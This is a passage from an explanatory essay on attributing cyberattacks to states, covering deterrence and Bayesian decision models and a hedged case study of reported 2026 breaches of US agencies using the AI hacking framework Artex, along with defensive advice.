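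Edwards and colleagues use the model to explain why some victims stayed silent. Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility under construction, and Japan did not directly accuse China of halting exports of rare earths to force the release of a detained fishing captain. Both victims probably knew who was responsible but had no good way to respond, so an accusation would only have made them look weak. A victim's silence is therefore poor evidence that a powerful suspect is innocent.

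By contrast, Edwards and colleagues argue that mounting public pressure led the US government to blame Russia for the 2016 intrusion into the Democratic National Committee, even though President Obama doubted that public shaming would have much effect. The model can't show how much of that decision came from pressure and how much from intelligence the government was still gathering.

In the model, an attacker that blame can't hurt will always attack, however good the victim is at attribution. An attacker that blame can hurt will still attack a victim that is sure to blame it, if it gains more from the attack than it loses from the blame. Better attribution alone therefore deters fewer attacks than one might expect. Edwards and colleagues also find that a large gap between two rivals' abilities can be dangerous, because the weaker one may strike first.

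The examples are plausible, but they don't really test the model. Nobody measured how much silence or blame would have harmed Syria. If a victim keeps quiet, one can conclude that *N* was smaller than *c*, and if it speaks, that *N* was larger, so almost any outcome fits. The model also leaves out victims who blame someone they know to be innocent, so it can't help detect a lie. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model victims who may retaliate against the wrong attacker, a danger covered in step eight.

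### The inputs are guesses

The conclusions of all these models depend on their assumptions, and in real cases nobody knows most of the numbers. Edwards and colleagues admit that finding reasonable values for their model is "clearly challenging". In the Bayesian example, the most important unknown is how often evidence looks clear against an innocent state. The example assumes 5%, which gives the cautious accuser a ratio of 12. If the true figure is 1%, the ratio is 60, and the accusation moves a reader from even odds to 98%. If it is 20%, the ratio is 3, and the reader reaches only 75%.

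Nobody has measured that rate, for the reasons given in step two. It probably also varies between cases, and should be higher when a capable rival would like to frame X, because a good forger tries to leave evidence that looks clear.

The example also allows only two possibilities, that X did it or didn't, whereas real accusations contain several claims, and each needs its own ratio. For instance, hacking activity during Shanghai office hours may have a ratio well above 1 for the claim that the hackers work in China, but close to 1 for the claim that the government employs them.

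Finally, the models of talk and disclosure assume that listeners understand the speaker's interests and reason perfectly about them. The guessers in the experiments by Jin and colleagues failed to do this even with five numbers and a simple rule, and an outsider reading about a hacking group has a much harder task.

The arithmetic is still useful if readers try a range of numbers. A reader might put the starting belief between 25% and 50%, the accuser's ratio between 1.9 and 12, and the confirmation's ratio between 1 and 4. The most sceptical combination gives 39%, and the most trusting gives 98%. That reader would be misleading others by reporting 88%, or even by calling X's guilt likely without saying how uncertain the estimate is.

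The same range shows what to investigate next. If the reader learned that the accuser was the cautious kind, the lowest estimate would rise from 39% to 80%. Learning that the confirmation was fully independent would raise it only to 72%. In this example, it is more useful to look into how the accuser has handled ambiguous evidence in the past.

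## Step eight: deciding what to do while the answer is uncertain

How sure someone needs to be that the state was responsible depends on what they are thinking of doing. The estimates in step seven ran from 39% to 98%, depending on how far a reader trusted the accuser and its supporters. Readers at both ends could agree to block the attackers' servers, because 39% is plenty for that. They would probably disagree about sanctions, and a reader at 39% would be right to oppose an air strike.

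### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose someone must either act against a suspect or leave it alone. Let *p* be the probability that the suspect is guilty. *B* is the benefit of acting against a guilty suspect, compared with doing nothing, and *C* is the cost of acting against an innocent one. On average, acting brings a gain of *pB* and a loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

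Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*. Dividing by *B* + *C* then gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Here are three cases with invented values:

| Decision | *C* | *B* | Act if the chance of guilt is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking suspicious internet addresses | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Imposing sanctions | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Armed retaliation | 19 | 1 | 95% |

Only the ratio of *C* to *B* matters, so each row can use its own units. Blocking a harmless address is a nuisance that an administrator can undo in a minute, but the organisation may lose its files if it leaves an attacker's address open. Sanctions against the wrong country hurt its people and the accuser's own exporters, and the real attacker gets away. Nobody can undo an air strike. In the Solar Sunrise case of 1998, Baliga and colleagues write, the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi over intrusions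 that turned out to be the work of teenagers.

The values depend on circumstances. If a hospital's patients book appointments through the same cloud address an attacker used last week, blocking it might have a *C* of 9, which would raise the threshold to 50%. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, lists 102 suspicious addresses but advises organisations to check them before blocking any. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that belonged to an attacker in October may now belong to a harmless business.

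The probability also has to be for the claim that the action depends on. A defender can block an address believing only that attackers are using it, but sanctions against a government also require believing that the government was behind the attack. The probabilities multiply, as in step one, so someone who is 90% sure that the hackers work from China, and 60% sure that the government directed them if they do, should be only 54% sure that both are true, well short of 75%.

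The formula compares acting now with never acting, but people can often wait. With the sanctions values and an 80% chance of guilt, acting now has an expected gain of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2. If an inquiry would settle the matter within a month, a government could wait and impose sanctions only on a guilty state, for an expected gain of 0.8. Even if the delay halved the benefit, the expected gain would be 0.4, twice that of acting immediately. Network defenders can rarely wait, because an inquiry may finish too late to protect their files. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes AI-driven intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

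Defenders can often act without knowing who sponsored an attack. Fixing a flaw or cancelling a stolen password works equally well whether the attacker is a spy, a criminal or a student. The sponsor's identity matters more for decisions aimed at the sponsor, such as a diplomatic protest.

Choosing *B* and *C* takes judgement, and someone who badly wants to act can always pick values that allow it. Writing the values down before reading the evidence makes this harder.

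### Hiding behind the usual suspect

A government's readiness to retaliate also affects how often others attack it. Baliga and colleagues model a defender that faces several possible attackers. After a possible attack, the defender sees evidence that points to the culprit only some of the time, then decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It gains by hitting the culprit and loses by hitting an innocent party.

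The defender can make three kinds of mistake:

- *False alarm:* it sees an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate a Russian attack.
- *Detection failure:* it misses a real attack. While Stuxnet was damaging their centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage.
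- *Misidentification:* it blames the wrong attacker, as American investigators did at first in Solar Sunrise.

The main result is that attackers who never speak to each other can still embolden each other. Suppose states A and B both attack a defender, and the evidence points to the right state 70% of the time and to the other state otherwise. The defender retaliates if it is at least 60% sure who attacked. When A and B attack equally often, evidence pointing to B is right 70% of the time, so the defender retaliates against B.

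Now suppose A starts to attack three times as often as B. Many of A's attacks leave evidence that points to B, so when the evidence points to B, B is the attacker only 44% of the time. The defender stops retaliating against B, although B has done nothing to hide its attacks. B can then attack more freely, and its extra attacks make A slightly less suspect.

Baliga and colleagues conclude that a country can't deter its rivals one at a time. If the United States concentrates on China and Russia, other states have less to fear, and their attacks give China and Russia more cover. In an extension of the model that covers false flags, attackers are more likely to imitate a state that is already aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute.

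The real examples fit the model but don't prove it. Baliga and colleagues argue that North Korea's and Iran's reputations made attacks less risky for Russia, which posed as North Korea when it attacked the 2018 Olympics and used Iranian tools in the Middle East. Nobody knows whether Russia would have attacked less if those countries had been less active, and the Iranian tools were useful to it even apart from disguising its role.

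#### Better attribution can weaken deterrence

Some improvements in attribution, such as reducing false alarms, always strengthen deterrence in the model. With fewer false alarms, an alarm more often means a real attack, so the defender is readier to respond, and a state that doesn't attack is less likely to face retaliation anyway. Detecting more attacks also helps if it doesn't affect how easily the defender can identify the attackers. Missing an attack can even be better for deterrence than detecting it and blaming the wrong state.

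Other improvements can backfire, including detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute. Suppose a defender has 100 cases in which the evidence points to X, and X is guilty in 70 of them. With the same 60% threshold, it retaliates. New sensors detect another 50 attacks that look much the same, but X carried out only 15 of them. X is now guilty in 85 of 150 cases, or 57%, so a defender that can't tell the two groups apart stops retaliating altogether.

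Pursuing too much certainty can also weaken deterrence. A defender might face 200 cases, be 70% sure of X's guilt in each, and retaliate every time. A new forensic test then splits them into 100 cases where X is 95% likely to be guilty and 100 where X is 45% likely to be guilty. If the defender now retaliates only in the first group, it wrongly punishes X five times instead of 60, which is much fairer. But X also gets away with 45 of its 140 attacks, up from none, and may decide to attack more often.

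A government could avoid some of this by committing in advance to a policy on retaliation. Baliga and colleagues find that the best policy may mean retaliating less after attacks that are particularly hard to attribute. It should be tougher on the states that are easiest to deter, which are not necessarily the ones that attack most.

The model leaves out much that the earlier steps covered, such as accusers who want to blame a particular rival. Its most useful lesson for an outside observer is that other attackers also know who the usual suspect is.

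### The breaches of November 2026

On 4 December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that anonymous US officials thought hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent breaches of government networks. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) names the reporters as Dustin Volz, Julian E. Barnes and Glenn Thrush. The officials said the hackers had used Artex, a program that uses AI agents for the successive steps of a break-in.

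The story covers three breaches, and the evidence differs for each. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) separates what agencies have confirmed from what unnamed officials said. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) and Constantin both relay how sure the officials were:

| System | What the agency has confirmed | Officials' view that China-linked hackers did it |
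|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis system used by the CIA and other agencies | ODNI confirmed an intrusion | Quite confident |
| FBI's National Crime Information Center | No public FBI statement | Likely |
| Agriculture Department's farm payment systems | A "cyber threat" forced them offline | Likely |

#### What the officials claimed

Two of the break-ins or disruptions are on record, and President Trump has acknowledged a recent breach at the FBI. It is much less clear how serious they were. *China Is Likely Behind Recent Cyber Attacks On CIA, FBI, USDA* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the Times did not know how far the hackers got and said these might have been "opportunistic probing attacks".

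The officials described the hackers as affiliated with China, without saying whether they worked for the Ministry of State Security, the army or a contractor. That description fits most of the spectrum of state responsibility in step one. "Most likely" is also vague. It may mean "very probably", but it could mean only that China is likelier than any other suspect, and when there are three or more suspects, the most likely one can have less than a 50% chance of being behind the attack.

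The claim is that AI probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. This is plausible because Artex's strength is speed, but the officials haven't publicly compared the intrusions with what the same hackers could do by hand. The FBI and CISA now call such agents "super intelligence". Readers shouldn't take this as a technical finding, since the FBI also describes Artex as a platform that runs on ordinary language models from outside companies.

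#### How good is the evidence?

According to YAC News, the officials pointed to the use of Artex, other forensic details and the choice of targets.

The use of Artex in an attack is weak evidence of who was responsible. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing, and took the code down on 8 October after attackers had abused it, but it had already spread. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported that researchers had found 8,427 Artex control panels open to the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the takedown. The researchers counted internet addresses, so they may have counted a panel twice if it changed address, and they missed panels behind firewalls.

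Both criminals and states use Artex, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026). YAC News reports that Microsoft has seen two Chinese state groups, two North Korean state groups and two criminal gangs using it. One campaign against South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, and the FBI considers that campaign financially motivated.

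The use of Artex in all three attacks is closer to a minor sign of Chinese involvement, though the New York Post called it a major one, according to Inquisitr. The FBI found that attackers mostly run Artex on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, because these are cheap and have few safeguards. A North Korean spy or a Cambodian gang that downloads Artex will therefore leave Chinese-looking traces without attempting a false flag.

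The targets provide a little more evidence. A foreign intelligence service would want access to an American intelligence system and a police database. A farm payment system is a stranger target for a spy, though an automated tool may take whatever it can get into. Officials and researchers also told the Times that it was unusual for Chinese operators to succeed at so many break-ins at once.

The security firm SpyCloud gave the newspaper research on a server that the hackers seemed to be renting. Activity on the server matched working hours in China, but this evidence has the same weakness as the office hours in the GTG-1002 case. The "other forensic details" could be much better evidence, but the accounts of the story don't describe them. The accusation against China is grade two on the scale from step two.

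The agencies could see their own logs and perhaps secret intelligence, so they may know far more than this. Artex also has to send its requests to a language model, and the company that runs the model, which is Chinese for most attackers, may have records of the attack.

#### Motives, denials and confirmations

The officials' anonymity makes their motives hard to judge. Trump had played down the recent disruptions, saying "It's life", and before a November summit with Xi Jinping he said of China that "they spy on us" and "we spy better". Officials who wanted a firmer response would have had a reason to talk to reporters, but so would officials who simply thought the public should know.

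No agency has formally accused China. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) reports that by Friday evening neither ODNI nor any of the affected agencies had publicly said who was responsible. In the opening of its announcement the next day, the FBI blamed "malicious cyber actors" without naming a country. A CISA alert dated 30 November did not name any victims or a country.

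Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the Times that Beijing opposed "the dissemination of disinformation for political purposes" and the use of cybersecurity to smear China. Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry used the same phrase about disinformation in August, in response to the accusations about QTFY. Because China gave this stock reply to two different accusations, it is not evidence about either.

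Dozens of outlets repeated the story within two days, but their source was the Times. Reuters said it could not independently verify the report. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) mentions similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany, which support the claim that such attacks are spreading but not the claim about these three. CrowdStrike said in October that a China-connected group had used Artex against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. This shows that such a group had the tool and an interest in governments, but not that it got into the FBI's database.

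A reasonable outsider might put the chance that China-linked hackers broke into the intelligence system at 60 to 80%. This range is a judgement based mainly on the report that officials who could see the evidence had grown more confident as they investigated. The estimate should be lower for the other two breaches. It should be lower still, perhaps below 50%, for the claim that the Chinese government directed any of the three, because nobody has publicly said what the link to the government was.

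### What three people could do about it

*A reporter* could responsibly write that unnamed US officials think China-linked hackers most likely breached the three systems, that no agency has said so publicly, and that China rejects the accusation. That would be accurate even if the officials turned out to be wrong, whereas "China hacked the CIA with AI" would not. Small changes in wording can mislead readers nearly as much. Constantin's article opens with the words "most likely", but they are missing from its headline. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* is a Reuters story under a headline about "classified" systems, although the intelligence system was unclassified.

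The reporter could go further if a named official made the accusation with evidence, or if SpyCloud published the server's address and another firm matched it to a known Chinese group. If a criminal gang turned out to have rented the server, a correction would deserve as much prominence as the original story. According to YAC News, the Justice Department made a similar correction in August, when it revised its announcement about QTFY's tools to say that the hackers had targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve but had not breached them.

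A network defender could conclude that attacks with Artex and similar tools are a present danger and start work the same day. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) explains that these tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, only faster and against more targets. It therefore recommends familiar measures, such as taking unnecessary systems off the internet, installing security updates promptly and using login methods that resist phishing. The FBI adds that systems should automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. It also suggests looking for the word "artex" in the labels that programs send when they contact a website, though attackers can change these labels.

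Proof that Beijing was responsible would change almost none of this. It might matter later, because a team that expects a patient spy may search longer for hidden access before declaring the network clean. It would be more useful to learn that one of the addresses from the FBI now belongs to a customer, because the defender should then unblock it.

*A legislator* could conclude that federal networks need better protection, whoever broke into them. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the news "a call to action" and urged the administration to rebuild CISA, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The agency has lost many staff and has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years. Thompson's party has its own reasons to criticise the administration, but the case for a stronger CISA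 would be about as good if criminals had carried out all three attacks.

Sanctions, by contrast, would require 75% confidence that the Chinese government was responsible, using the invented values above, and the public evidence falls short of that. A legislator, unlike most readers, can ask the agencies in a closed hearing how confident they are about each breach separately, what connects the hackers to the government, and which other suspects they ruled out and how. CISA could also tell Congress how many federal agencies such tools have affected, a figure its spokesperson declined to give Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.

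An intercepted order or a payment from a Chinese ministry could be enough evidence for a legislator to support sanctions, even if the public never saw it. Another hundred attacks using Artex would not be enough, because they would show only that the tool is popular.
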